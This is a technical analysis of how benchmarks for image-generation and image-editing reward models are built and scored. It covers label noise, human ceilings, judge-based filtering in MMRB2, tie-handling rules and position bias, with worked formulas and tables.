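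A consensus between two specialists is weaker evidence than two matching judgements made separately. Suppose each specialist is right 85% of the time. If they judge separately and happen to agree, the shared answer is right about 97% of the time, since both would have had to make the same mistake for it to be wrong. If the second specialist always defers to the first, they agree every time but are right only 85% of the time. The final ranking looks the same in both cases. Real discussions presumably fall somewhere in between. They can improve a label, for example when one specialist points out that a face has changed and the other reconsiders, but the result should still count as one careful judgement rather than two.

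The agreement between teams is better evidence, because the teams did not consult one another. But all the annotators were specialists in generative AI, who may overlook or overvalue the same things.

### How wrong labels limit measured accuracy

Let $a$ be a reward model's true accuracy, the share of pairs on which it favours the image people really prefer, and let $e$ be the share of labels that are wrong. The reward model gets credit in two situations. Either it is right and the label is right, or it is wrong and the label is wrong in the same way. If the two kinds of error are independent, its measured accuracy is

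$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, this gives $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. A perfect reward model would score $1 - e$, or 90%. One can also run the formula backwards to estimate the true accuracy from the measured one:

$$a = \frac{m-e}{1-2e}.$$

Independence is a strong assumption. With the same 90% accuracy and 10% wrong labels, the reward model would score 80% if its mistakes never fell on the mislabelled pairs and 100% if they always did. More overlap than chance would produce is likely, because close pairs are hard for both people and models, and because a reward model trained on human labels can learn annotators' systematic errors. The backwards formula then overestimates the reward model's accuracy.

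Agreement provides a rough estimate of $e$. If two annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate, they agree with probability $\bar{P} = (1-e)^2 + e^2$, and so

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2\bar{P} - 1}}{2}.$$

The 78.1% agreement between annotators in HPDv2 implies that a single annotator's label differs from what most people would choose 12.5% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would then match only 87.5% of such labels. For ImageRewardDB, 65.3% agreement implies an error rate of 22% and a limit of 78%. The test labels in ImageRewardDB are probably more accurate than this, because Xu and colleagues took them from annotators who agreed more with the researchers. The same calculation would give an error rate of about 2% for MMRB2, but it isn't valid there, because the votes used to measure agreement were also used to choose which pairs to keep.

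### The human ceiling

The human ceiling is the score a person would get on the benchmark. A reward model can score above this ceiling without judging images better than people do, although researchers often treat it as the most a model could achieve. When a person is scored against another person's choices, errors by either one lower the score. A reward model that always chose the image most people prefer would lose points only for errors in the labels. If each person errs independently on 12.5% of comparisons, two people agree 78.1% of the time, and this ideal model scores 87.5%.

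*Human Preference Score v2* reports that individual annotators agreed with each other 78.1% of the time and with the annotators' averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. The reward model HPSv2 scored 83.3%, which the paper attributes to the model learning from many annotators and so picking up their average preference. HPSv2 passed the human ceiling if that ceiling is agreement between two annotators, but not if it is agreement with the averaged ranking.

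The same comparison gives an implausible result for ImageRewardDB, where annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time but with the annotators' majority only 53.9% of the time. A majority should be easier to match than an individual, so the second figure probably results from how Xu and colleagues formed the majority, and it can't be used as a ceiling.

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore "superhuman" because it predicted users' choices better than outside raters did, though they acknowledge that the raters did not know what the users had in mind. A stricter standard would be how often users would repeat their own choices.

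ImagenHub's annotators rated edits on a three-level scale. The rank correlation between one person's ratings and another's was 41.84, where 100 would be perfect, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge reached 41.62. A judge could score well above the human figure, which Wu and colleagues describe as a practical upper bound, because individual ratings are noisy. Under standard assumptions, a model that captured everything the raters have in common would have a correlation with each of them of $\sqrt{0.42}$, or about 0.65.

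Hu and colleagues report human accuracy above 90% on MMRB2. That figure appears to measure agreement among the annotators whose votes decided which pairs to keep, so a new annotator would probably score lower, and the gap between people and model judges is probably smaller than it seems. Testing a few new annotators would be an inexpensive way to settle this.

### Error or taste?

The best argument for removing disputed pairs is that their labels contain little information. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this for text answers by asking ten people to repeat their choices after three days. They favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of the comparisons where they had first called one answer much better, and in 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then used only the strong preferences for testing. The sample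 is too small to be sure that strong and slight preferences differ, and choices between images may be more stable. Still, if people reverse their slight preferences about 40% of the time, training a reward model on those preferences would probably help little.

However, some disagreements between annotators reflect lasting differences in taste, which a benchmark of human preference ought to record. Removing disputed pairs also removes many of the close comparisons that matter most in best-of-N selection.

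Researchers can't separate error from taste just by collecting more votes. A 60–40 split among a hundred people could mean that sixty reliably prefer one image and forty the other, or that everyone is unsure and might choose differently if asked again. To tell which, researchers need to know how often annotators repeat their own choices. When annotators agree with each other 70% of the time, their disagreements are mostly inconsistency if they also repeat their own choices 70% of the time, but mostly taste if they repeat them 95% of the time. In the second case, discarding the disputed comparisons throws away good data.

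A benchmark can also keep disputed pairs without treating one answer as correct. *VBVR-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for video, collects ten votes per pair and gives an automatic evaluator credit equal to the share of annotators who chose the same outcome. The evaluator scores 0.6 or 0.4 on a pair that splits six to four, and 1 or 0 on a unanimous pair. Close pairs then have less influence on the result, and no one has to choose a cutoff between clear and close pairs. The maximum possible score falls below 100%, to 77.5% on average for the even mix of clear and close pairs above, so results should be reported with that maximum.

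*TIT-Score* (2025) collects even more votes but reduces them to a single label. Fifteen people judge each pair of images, and an image wins if at least eight people express a preference and at least 75% of those prefer it. An image can therefore win with six votes, against two for the other image and seven for a tie, and get the same label as an image that wins all fifteen.

Ten or fifteen votes per pair is expensive, and most benchmarks have three or fewer. With three votes, a two-to-one split is weak evidence of anything. In the even mix above, about one such split in six comes from a clear pair on which an annotator made a mistake. Dropping these pairs is reasonable when testing whether a reward model makes obvious mistakes, as long as the score is described as accuracy on clear pairs. Publishing the dropped pairs with their votes would cost almost nothing more and would let others measure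 how reward models do on them.

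## How the choice of pairs affects the result

A reward model's pairwise accuracy is an average over all the pairs in a benchmark, so it depends on how many of them are easy. Two images from different image models often differ a good deal in quality, while two from the same model tend to be closer. If a share $w$ of the pairs are same-model pairs, the overall accuracy is

$$A = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}.$$

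A reward model that is right on 70% of same-model pairs and 80% of different-model pairs will score 78% on a benchmark where one pair in five is a same-model pair, and 72% on one where four in five are. The right mix depends on what the reward model is for, since ranking image models involves comparing the outputs of different models, while reinforcement learning compares outputs from a single model.

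### Why reinforcement learning compares outputs of one model

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) explains, the image model makes several outputs for the same request, and the method judges each by how its score compares with the rest of the group. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes this kind of training for a large image model, and *HP-Edit* (2026) applies it to editing. If the scores in a group have an average of $\bar r$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the "advantage" of an image with score $r_i$ is

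$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative advantage less likely. The formula uses no images from other models, so a reward model's ability to tell a strong image model from a weak one doesn't help here.

Suppose four edits score 3.1, 2.6, 2.4 and 1.9. Their advantages are 1.39, 0.23, −0.23 and −1.39. If they instead score 2.506, 2.501, 2.499 and 2.494, the differences are a hundred times smaller but the advantages are the same. The scores therefore affect training just as strongly when the reward model can barely separate the edits. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this "illusory advantage". It reports that reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images from one prompt, and that the image model then learns to exploit meaningless differences between them.

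The method also needs variety within each group, which *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) calls a key requirement. Many current image models turn random noise into a picture through a series of fixed steps. Flow-GRPO, the first successful use of GRPO for image generation according to the survey, adds fresh noise during those steps. This makes the images in a group differ more, but mathematically the model's overall distribution of images stays the same.

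*CAST* (2026) argues that preference-based reward models are now ineffective for this kind of training. It scored 307,772 images from four strong image models with PickScore and with GenEval 2, which checks separately for each thing the prompt asks for. PickScore's standard deviation was only 4.5% to 4.8% of its mean, compared with 17.7% to 22.5% for GenEval 2. These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because adding a constant to every PickScore would change them without changing any comparison between images, and GRPO rescales the scores anyway. Only labelled pairs of images from the same model can show whether PickScore's small differences match human preference.

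A reward model that works well with one image model may not work as well with another, either. Su and colleagues used several reward models for best-of-N selection with four image models, then checked the chosen images with GenEval, an automatic test of how well a picture matches its prompt. Their own reward model did best with all four, but some of the others ranked near the top with one image model and in the middle with another.

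### Same-model and different-model pairs in MMRB2

Hu and colleagues report that 57.4% of the pairs in MMRB2 are same-model pairs. That figure probably excludes the image-reasoning task, since the published accuracies imply that same-model pairs make up about 57% of the text-to-image pairs, 53% of the editing pairs and only about 25% of the reasoning pairs. The table gives the five best judges' percentage accuracy on the text-to-image and editing tasks.

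| Judge | Text-to-image, same model | Text-to-image, different models | Editing, same model | Editing, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4 | 79.7 | 71.0 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8 | 75.6 | 71.7 | 76.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4 | 73.4 | 66.7 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6 | 71.4 | 65.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1 | 71.0 | 64.5 | 70.5 |

Every judge scored 4.5 to 11.9 points lower on same-model pairs than on different-model pairs. The margin of error on each difference is about ±5 points, so the smallest differences could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear. On text-to-image, Qwen3-VL-32B scored slightly higher on different-model pairs than Gemini 3 Pro did on same-model pairs. If those two scores had come from separate benchmarks, a reader comparing them would conclude that the judges were about equally good.

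Because guessing gives 50% accuracy, the drop from different-model to same-model pairs is proportionally larger when measured as a margin over guessing. In text-to-image, Gemini 3 Pro beats guessing by 29.7 points on different-model pairs and by 20.4 on same-model pairs, so its margin shrinks by about a third. Qwen3-VL-32B's margin shrinks by more than half, from 21.0 points to 9.1.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the quality gap, since outputs from the same model tend to be closer in quality and require finer judgements. Results on their reasoning task support this explanation. Every pair in that task has one sound answer and one with a wrong result or faulty reasoning, so the gap is clear even when both answers come from the same model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.7% on same-model pairs and 79.8% on different-model pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on same-model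 pairs.

Two other causes may contribute to the drop, although neither is established. First, a judge can do fairly well on different-model pairs by favouring the look of a generally better image model. This would help in MMRB2's text-to-image comparisons, where people preferred GPT-image-1's pictures 60.4% of the time and FLUX's only 36.8%, but it can't help when both pictures come from the same model. Second, labels for same-model pairs may be less accurate, because people also find close comparisons difficult. Hu and colleagues publish annotator agreement for each task but not for each kind of pair, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the labels.

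### How nine judges preselected the pairs

MMRB2's mix of easy and hard pairs is partly the work of the model judges that filtered the pairs before people saw them. The filter worked as follows for text-to-image and editing:

1. Nine judges compared the two images in each pair. They were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, three sizes of Gemma 3, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.
2. Each judge saw the pair twice, with the images in opposite orders, because models tend to favour whichever image comes first. This gave 18 verdicts per pair.
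3. Hu and colleagues dropped the pair if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. In practice this means 17 of the 18, since 16 is only 89%.
4. The remaining pairs went to the human annotators.

The filter may remove fewer pairs than its description suggests. A judge that always picks the first image casts one vote for each image, so one of its verdicts always dissents. If two of the nine judges did this, no pair could reach 17 matching verdicts and the filter would remove nothing. None of the nine is likely to pick the first image every time, but the smallest ones scored close to chance on text-to-image pairs (50.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 51.7% for Gemma 3 4B). Their erratic verdicts probably kept the filter from removing some fairly easy pairs.

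Removing easy pairs lowers accuracy for almost every judge, while removing pairs on which people disagree tends to raise it. Gemini 3 Pro's 74.4% on text-to-image therefore doesn't estimate how often it would agree with people on ordinary pairs. Removing easy pairs probably also narrowed the accuracy gap between same-model and different-model pairs, since pairs from different models should more often have an obvious winner and so would have been removed more often.

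The filter would also remove pairs on which all the judges made the same mistake, because it checked only whether they agreed, not whether they were right. If all nine preferred a picture with an impossible elbow because none of them noticed it, the pair would be removed before any person could disagree. MMRB2 is therefore poorly suited to finding mistakes shared by the models of 2025.

### Whether the filter disadvantages its own judges

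Hu and colleagues later ranked fifteen models, including all nine judges from the filter. The six models not used in the filter were Gemini 3 Pro, four Qwen3-VL models and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. These six include the best model overall, Gemini 3 Pro, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B.

The filter may bias the results somewhat against the nine judges it uses. It removes a pair only when nearly all of them agree on it, and they are usually right on easy pairs, so each loses pairs it would almost certainly have got right. A judge outside the filter will have disagreed with the majority on a few of those pairs, so it loses fewer correct answers.

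Suppose two judges are each right on 750 of 1,000 pairs, and the filter removes 300. The judge that took part was right on 280 of those, and the outsider on 263. On the remaining 700 pairs, the first scores 470 (67.1%) and the second 487 (69.6%). Two equally good judges now appear 2.4 points apart. In general, if the filter removes a share $d$ of the pairs, it shifts the difference between two judges by

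$$\frac{d}{1-d}\,\big(c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}\big),$$

where $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are their accuracies on the removed pairs.

By the same formula, the bias probably doesn't explain all of Gemini 3 Pro's 3.9-point lead over GPT-5 in text-to-image. If the filter removed 30% of the pairs (an assumed figure, because Hu and colleagues don't report the real one), Gemini 3 Pro would have to be about 9 points less accurate than GPT-5 on the removed pairs to erase the lead, and such a strong judge is unlikely to do that badly on such easy pairs. In editing, Gemini 3 Pro leads by only 1.1 points, and a deficit of less than 3 points on the removed pairs would erase that lead.

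All of this is inference about MMRB2, but Phang, Chen and colleagues tested the same effect directly on language benchmarks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They filtered the test sets of four language tasks with an algorithm called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the examples and removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right. They repeated this with each of 18 models as the filter and then ranked all 18 on the remaining examples.

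Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter was based on the same pretrained model, and none rose. The ranking of the other models also changed, especially after filtering with strong models. On one task, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Human annotators had also agreed least on the examples that remained.

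MMRB2 filters pairs much less aggressively. It uses nine models from several developers instead of one, and removes only the pairs on which nearly all of them agree. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining different models may reduce the unfairness to any one of them, and Hu and colleagues make the same argument for their own filter. MMRB2 also drops pairs on which people disagree, which addresses much of the problem with contentious examples. Its filter probably does introduce a small bias, which should matter only for close rankings.

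A rough comparison with EditReward-Compass doesn't settle whether MMRB2's filter puts the models used in it at a disadvantage. People rather than model judges chose the pairs in EditReward-Compass, so those models should do relatively better there. GPT-4.1 does, leading Qwen3-VL-32B in editing by 0.9 points on MMRB2 and by 8.2 on EditReward-Compass. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was also in the filter, does relatively worse, trailing Qwen3-VL-8B by 4.6 points on MMRB2 and by 10.3 on EditReward-Compass. The two benchmarks differ in so many other ways that the comparison may not show the filter's effect. Having people label a sample of the removed pairs would measure it properly.

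### EditReward-Compass: imitating reinforcement learning

EditReward-Compass, released in May 2026, was designed to show reward models the kind of edits they would meet during training. Its 2,251 preference pairs use requests from Edit-Compass, a companion benchmark for image models with 2,388 requests in 36 tasks. For some tasks, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 proposed instructions for real photographs and people chose among them. For others, specialists devised the scene and the instruction, and a program generated the visual puzzles and their solutions.

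To imitate reinforcement learning, the researchers had each image model produce a whole group of edits for every request and added randomness in the manner of Flow-GRPO. They adjusted the amount of noise and the number of generation steps for each model, so that the edits varied but still looked clean. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* gives these settings:

| Image model | Edits per request | Noise level | Steps | Edits in total |
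|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 12 | 0.7 | 30 | 17,736 |
| BAGEL-Think | 12 | 0.7 | 30 | 17,736 |
| FLUX-Kontext | 16 | 0.8 | 21 | 20,656 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 16 | 0.3 | 20 | 23,648 |
| OmniGen2 | 16 | – | 36 | 23,648 |
| UniWorld-V2 | 16 | 0.7 | 15 | 23,648 |

That makes about 127,000 edits. Dividing by the group sizes gives 1,478 requests for each model except FLUX-Kontext, which has 1,291 because it doesn't accept multiple input images.

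Requests that need world knowledge or puzzle-solving were too hard for most open image models. Qwen-Image-Edit, the best open model overall, averaged 4.24 out of 5 on general edits but only 1.06 on the puzzles, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader. If all sixteen edits of a puzzle fail, annotators have no basis for preferring one. For these 15 of the 36 tasks, the researchers instead collected edits from ten different models, including the much stronger Nano Banana Pro. Such pairs don't resemble those in reinforcement learning, and a reward model might get many of them right just by recognising the stronger model's work.

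Eight specialists in image editing did the labelling. Three of them reviewed the edits independently and proposed preference pairs, discussing unclear cases until they agreed or dropped them. The other five then checked whether each proposed pair had a valid task and a correct preference. A pair stayed in only if all five confirmed it.

This procedure makes wrong labels unlikely, but it also makes the benchmark less like reinforcement learning. A group of 16 edits contains 120 possible pairs, and a group of 12 contains 66, so the sampled edits could form about 880,000 same-model pairs. The benchmark includes at most one in 390 of these, and annotators chose them because one edit was clearly better. Although the edits are realistic, these pairs are easier than the real task, because during training the reward model has to score every edit in the group, including the many that people could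 hardly tell apart. The image models also had not yet been trained against the reward model under test, so the benchmark doesn't include the odd pictures an image model may learn to make to raise its score.

EditReward-Compass's comparison with earlier benchmarks wrongly lists MMRB2 as having only pairs from different models. In about half of MMRB2's editing pairs, both images come from the same model. MMRB2 is also more informative about how much harder same-model pairs are, because it reports accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair, while EditReward-Compass gives only combined results.

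### Which requests are hard to judge

Difficulty also depends on the request. MMRB2's results by prompt source show this most clearly in editing. The table gives three judges' accuracy in per cent.

| Source of the editing request | Pairs | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the picture | 114 | 84.6 | 83.3 | 77.6 |
| RISE-Bench | 84 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 71.4 |
| HQ-Edit | 53 | 79.2 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
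| Emu-Edit | 329 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| DreamBench++ | 242 | 70.0 | 71.3 | 63.6 |
| Several input images | 178 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 64.9 |

All sixteen judges in the full breakdown were more accurate on text-heavy edits (74.3% on average) than on edits with several input images (60.4%). Text gives a judge something definite to check. In one published example, the losing edit lacks much of the writing the instruction asked for, while the winner has only small errors in the fine print. Edits with several input images require more comparisons. More than half of them have three inputs, so the judge has to check that the right parts of all three appear in the edited image.

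Requests that are hard for an image model aren't always hard for a judge. Judges did well on the reasoning edits from RISE-Bench, perhaps because a failure of reasoning is easy to see in the finished image. Scores varied less in text-to-image, where Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 71.2% on WISE to 80.1% on RealUnify.

The mix of requests can also change which judge comes first. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 by 4.2 points on Emu-Edit, the largest source, but trails it by 2.6 on edits with several input images. There are too few pairs to be certain of either difference, but a benchmark made mostly of multi-image edits could plausibly have ranked GPT-5 first.

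A model's overall score also depends on how many pairs test each quality. Judging from the published scores for EditReward-Compass, about two-thirds of its pairs test instruction following (including the use of world knowledge), just over a quarter test consistency, and only about 150 test visual quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.2% on instruction following, 60.0% on consistency and 44.6% on visual quality, and 74.3% overall. If the three qualities counted equally, its overall score would be 62.6%.

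The editing benchmarks differ widely in the tasks they cover. Kan and colleagues test the same reward models on three of them, which is safer than relying on one.

| Benchmark | Range of editing tasks | Source of the two edits | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditScore-ERB | 13 tasks | Mostly different models | Several changes at once; some strong image models |
| EditReward-ERB | 7 categories, or 8 tasks by the EditReward-Compass paper's count | Mostly different models | Many edits with similar human scores |
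| MMRB2 (editing) | 6 sources | About half from one model | Several input images; few obvious pairs |
| EditReward-Compass | 36 tasks | One model for most tasks, different models for the rest | Puzzles, world knowledge, instructions drawn on the picture |

EditReward-Compass has the widest range, but its 36 tasks average only 63 pairs each, so a score of 75% on one task would have a margin of error of about ±11 points. Some tasks are also far from everyday editing, such as marking the cheapest route across a map or the most valuable set of objects within a budget.

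Developers of training data can control difficulty more directly. *Think Before You Score* (2026) measures a pair's difficulty by the difference between the two images' scores, then balances easy, medium and hard pairs for both generation and editing. Benchmarks with human scores for each image could report accuracy separately for these three groups. A developer could then give the most weight to accuracy on hard pairs for reinforcement learning, as long as enough people had judged those pairs to make the labels reliable.

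## How scoring rules change the result

Two research teams could test the same reward model on the same pairs and publish very different accuracies if they count the model's answers differently. Ties make the largest difference. A model that gives whole-number scores will often give two edits the same score. A benchmark can count that as an error, as half a success or, if people also saw no difference, as the right answer.

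### Equal scores counted as errors

In EditScore-ERB, Luo and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the edit people preferred gets a strictly higher score. Let $t$ be the share of pairs on which the model gives equal scores, and $q$ its accuracy on the other pairs. Its strict accuracy is

$$A_{\text{strict}} = (1-t)\,q.$$

A model that ties on 40% of pairs and is right on 70% of the rest scores 42%. That looks worse than tossing a coin, but when the model's scores differ, it is right more than twice as often as it is wrong. Another rule gives half a point for each tie, which is what a coin toss would earn on average:

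$$A_{\text{half}} = (1-t)\,q + \frac{t}{2}.$$

The same model then scores 62%, and a model that knows nothing scores 50% however often it ties.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model used as a judge, scored 32.5% on consistency in EditScore-ERB, which counts ties as errors. The model very likely gave both edits the same score on many pairs. If it had never tied, reversing its verdicts would have produced a score of 67.5%, higher than GPT-5's 66.9%. If it was only guessing when its scores differed, it tied on 35% of pairs; if it was right 65% of the time when they differed, it tied on half. Luo and colleagues don't report tie rates, so the result doesn't show how well the model judges consistency. They also describe the 72-billion-parameter version's 43.5% as worse than random chance, which doesn't follow when ties count as errors.

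The way judges produce their scores makes ties likely. The prompt asks for whole numbers from 0 to 25, and the consistency score is one of these numbers. The overall score is the geometric mean of a score for carrying out the edit and a score for visual quality, so it is zero if either is zero. In one published example, the instruction was to make a man handsome, and the edit smoothed his skin slightly. EditScore's output described no visible difference and gave 0 for the edit and 20 for visual quality, so the overall score was 0. Two edits that both get 0 for carrying out the instruction will tie overall, even if one looks much better.

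### Averaging several runs

EditScore writes a short explanation before each score, and both can change from run to run. When Luo and colleagues ran EditScore-7B four times on each edit and averaged the scores, its overall accuracy rose from 65.9% to 72.7%. Averaging reduces random variation, but it also turns whole-number scores into fractions, so two edits tie less often.

Even a fairly low tie rate could explain the whole gain of 6.8 points. If averaging broke every tie and got half of those pairs right, a single-run tie rate of 13.6% would be enough. If it got 70% of them right, a rate of 9.7% would be enough.

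The results for individual qualities fit this explanation. Accuracy rose by about 13 points on both instruction following (59.2% to 72.2%) and consistency (59.1% to 72.0%), nearly twice the overall gain. Each of those scores comes from one whole number, so ties should be more common there than in the overall score, which combines several. Two runs were enough to raise overall accuracy to 71.4%, four-fifths of the full gain, but this is weaker evidence because evening out random variation would also bring most of its benefit in the first few runs.

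Portrait retouching shows the effect most clearly. EditScore-7B's accuracy there doubled from 28.4% to 56.9%, and Luo and colleagues conclude that several runs bring out the model's latent knowledge. But those percentages correspond to 31 and 62 correct answers on 109 pairs, and 62 out of 109 is within sampling error of 50%. The model may instead have gone from tying on about half the pairs to guessing on them.

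Breaking ties is still useful if the model gets more than half of them right. Best-of-N selection has to pick one image even when several have the same score, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which all the scores are equal. Reporting accuracy with half credit for ties, before and after averaging, would show how much of the gain is beyond what random tie-breaking would produce, because breaking ties at random does not change that figure on average.

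### When people see no difference

EditScore-ERB leaves out pairs that people ranked equal. *R²LR* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) kept such pairs in a test of edits that take something, such as an object or a style, from a reference picture. People scored both edits in each of 1,000 pairs from 0 to 5 on four qualities: use of the reference picture, instruction following, preservation of the source picture, and visual quality.

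The paper reports two kinds of accuracy. Tie-aware accuracy covers all pairs, and a model gets credit for a human tie only if it also ties. Non-tie accuracy covers only the pairs in which people scored one item higher, and counts a tie by the model as an error. The table shows each accuracy as a percentage, averaged over the four qualities.

| Model | Tie-aware accuracy | Non-tie accuracy |
|---|---|---|
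| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.9 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.9 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.3 | 56.4 |
| R²LR's trained reward model | 59.4 | 77.2 |

Qwen3-VL-32B does 15.5 points worse when human ties are left out, while R²LR's own model does 17.8 points better. Huang and colleagues explain that Qwen3-VL-32B often gives both edits the same score, which earns credit when people also scored them equally.

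Tie-aware accuracy can therefore reward a judge for not distinguishing between edits. The published results imply that people gave equal visual quality scores to at least 39% of the pairs. A program that called every pair a tie would have a tie-aware accuracy of at least 39% on visual quality, compared with 49.7% for R²LR's model, but its non-tie accuracy would be zero.

Non-tie accuracy has the opposite problem. R²LR's model outputs decimals, which are almost never equal, while the judges give whole numbers. A program that gave each edit a random decimal would score about 50%, twice as high as Qwen3-VL-32B and only slightly lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Output format therefore explains part of the difference between 24.3% and 77.2%.

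R²LR's model, at 77.2%, would still beat Qwen3-VL-32B if ties earned half credit. Even if all of Qwen3-VL-32B's errors were ties, its accuracy would rise only to 62.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol could reach at most 78.2%, slightly above R²LR's model, but only if all of its errors were ties, which is very unlikely.

To calculate tie-aware accuracy for a model with decimal scores, researchers also have to choose how small a difference counts as a tie. A wider threshold catches more human ties but loses correct answers on close pairs. Huang and colleagues use a separate threshold for each quality, and they count the judges' whole-number scores as tied only when they are equal.

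### Getting a whole group right

EditReward-ERB gives a model credit for a group of edits only if the model gets every relation in the group right. Suppose people prefer edit A to B and B to C, and a reward model scores them 3.1, 2.0 and 2.2. Pairwise accuracy would give the model 67% for getting two of the three relations right, but EditReward-ERB gives it no credit because it ranks C above B.

The chance of ranking a group of edits correctly by guessing falls quickly as the group grows. If there are no ties, $k$ edits can be ranked in $k!$ ways, so a random ranking is correct with probability $1/k!$. The table compares this probability with the random baseline and the GPT-5 results that Wu and colleagues report, all in per cent.

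| | Two edits | Three edits | Four edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking without ties (calculated) | 50 | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| Published random baseline | 25.81 | 11.33 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5 | 57.53 | 38.51 | 12.84 |

The published baseline for pairs is about half the 50% a coin toss would get. It probably comes from a program that chose among four answers, including different kinds of tie. Wu and colleagues report nearly the same baseline, 25.90%, for GenAI-Bench, where voters had four options. GPT-5's 57.53% is more than twice the published baseline, but if every pair has a winner, it is only 7.5 points better than a coin toss. That advantage is barely larger than the margin of error, which is ±7.1 points with about 186 pairs.

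GPT-5 ranked more of the larger groups correctly than it would have if it had got each relation right independently 57.53% of the time, its accuracy on pairs. That would have given 19% for groups of three and 3.6% for groups of four. The relations aren't independent when a model scores each edit, though, because scores that put A above B and B above C also put A above C.

Larger groups distinguish good models from random guessing more clearly. GPT-5 ranked groups of four correctly about three times as often as chance, but pairs only 1.15 times as often. But a few groups of four can decide the result, since even good models rank few of them correctly. GPT-5 ranked about 19 of 148 correctly, and the best model on these groups, Gemini 2.0 Flash, ranked 20.

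The all-or-nothing rule also suits some uses better than others. It penalizes swapping the two worst edits in a group as much as choosing the wrong winner, although the swap doesn't affect best-of-N selection. In reinforcement learning, the order of all the edits matters, but a mostly correct order is still useful, and the rule gives it no credit.

### Absolute error and rank correlation

The measure that Zhao and colleagues use for FIRM-Bench is mean absolute error:

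$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i - h_i|,$$

where $s_i$ is the model's score for image $i$ and $h_i$ is the human score. Lower is better.

A lower error doesn't always mean a better ranking. If people score three edits 5, 4 and 2, a reward model that scores them 4, 3 and 1 has an error of 1.0, although it ranks them perfectly. A model that scores them 4, 4 and 3 has an error of 0.67 but ties the best two. The first model would be more useful for best-of-N selection, while the second might be better for deciding which images are good enough to keep.

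In Huang and colleagues' study, error fell without much reason for the ranking to improve. They corrected a model's scores for systematic bias, such as consistent harshness, and its average error on 1,902 edits fell from 1.17 to 0.99. For each quality, all edits made from the same instruction get the same correction, so every 2 might become a 3. As long as the correction never moves a lower score above a higher one, it can't reverse the order of two of these edits. It can create new ties, because the corrected scores are rounded to whole numbers.

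Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores. Researchers rank all the images by the model's scores and again by the human scores, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of ranks. A reward model that always scores images exactly one point lower than humans do therefore still gets the maximum of 100.

Rank correlation and pairwise accuracy are different scales, so the correlation of 41.84 that Wu and colleagues report between people on ImagenHub can't be compared directly with a pairwise accuracy of 70%. If scores followed a bell curve, a rank correlation of 41.84 would mean that two people put about 64% of random pairs of edits in the same order. EditReward's correlation of 36.18 would correspond to about 62%, so a gap of nearly six points in correlation would be a gap of about two points in pairwise accuracy.

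ImagenHub's three-level ratings also limit how high the correlation can go. If the raters used each level equally often, a model that gave finer scores and ranked every higher-rated edit above every lower-rated one would reach only about 94. If they put 80% of the edits in the lowest level and 10% in each of the others, it would reach about 70. The correlation also covers edits made from different instructions, so a model can raise it by recognising which requests tend to fail. A model can't do this on a preference pair, because both edits answer the same request.

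### Judging in both orders

A judge that picks between two images shown together can avoid ties because it doesn't need to score them. However, its choice may depend on which image comes first. Wu and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on GenAI-Bench by always putting the better edit on the left, then always on the right. The judge scored 55.28% with the better edit on the left and 50.16% with it on the right.

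Shuffling the images stops this bias from systematically helping or hurting a judge, but it doesn't show which verdicts depended on the order. Some of the judge's correct answers will still be correct only because of where the images were placed.

Hu and colleagues had judges compare each MMRB2 pair in both orders, and seem to have counted each order as half a pair. Gemini 3 Pro's published accuracy on the 114 edits with text in the picture is 84.6%, or 96.5 pairs, which would be impossible if each pair were scored only as right or wrong.

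Verdicts that change with the order have the same effect as ties. Let $b$ be the share of pairs on which the judge changes its choice when the images swap places, and $q$ its accuracy on the rest. Averaging the two orders gives

$$(1-b)\,q + \frac{b}{2},$$

while a stricter rule that requires the right answer in both orders gives $(1-b)q$. If a judge changes its choice on 20% of pairs and is right on 80% of the rest, it scores 74% by averaging and 64% by the stricter rule. A judge that always picks the first image scores 50% by averaging and zero by the stricter rule.

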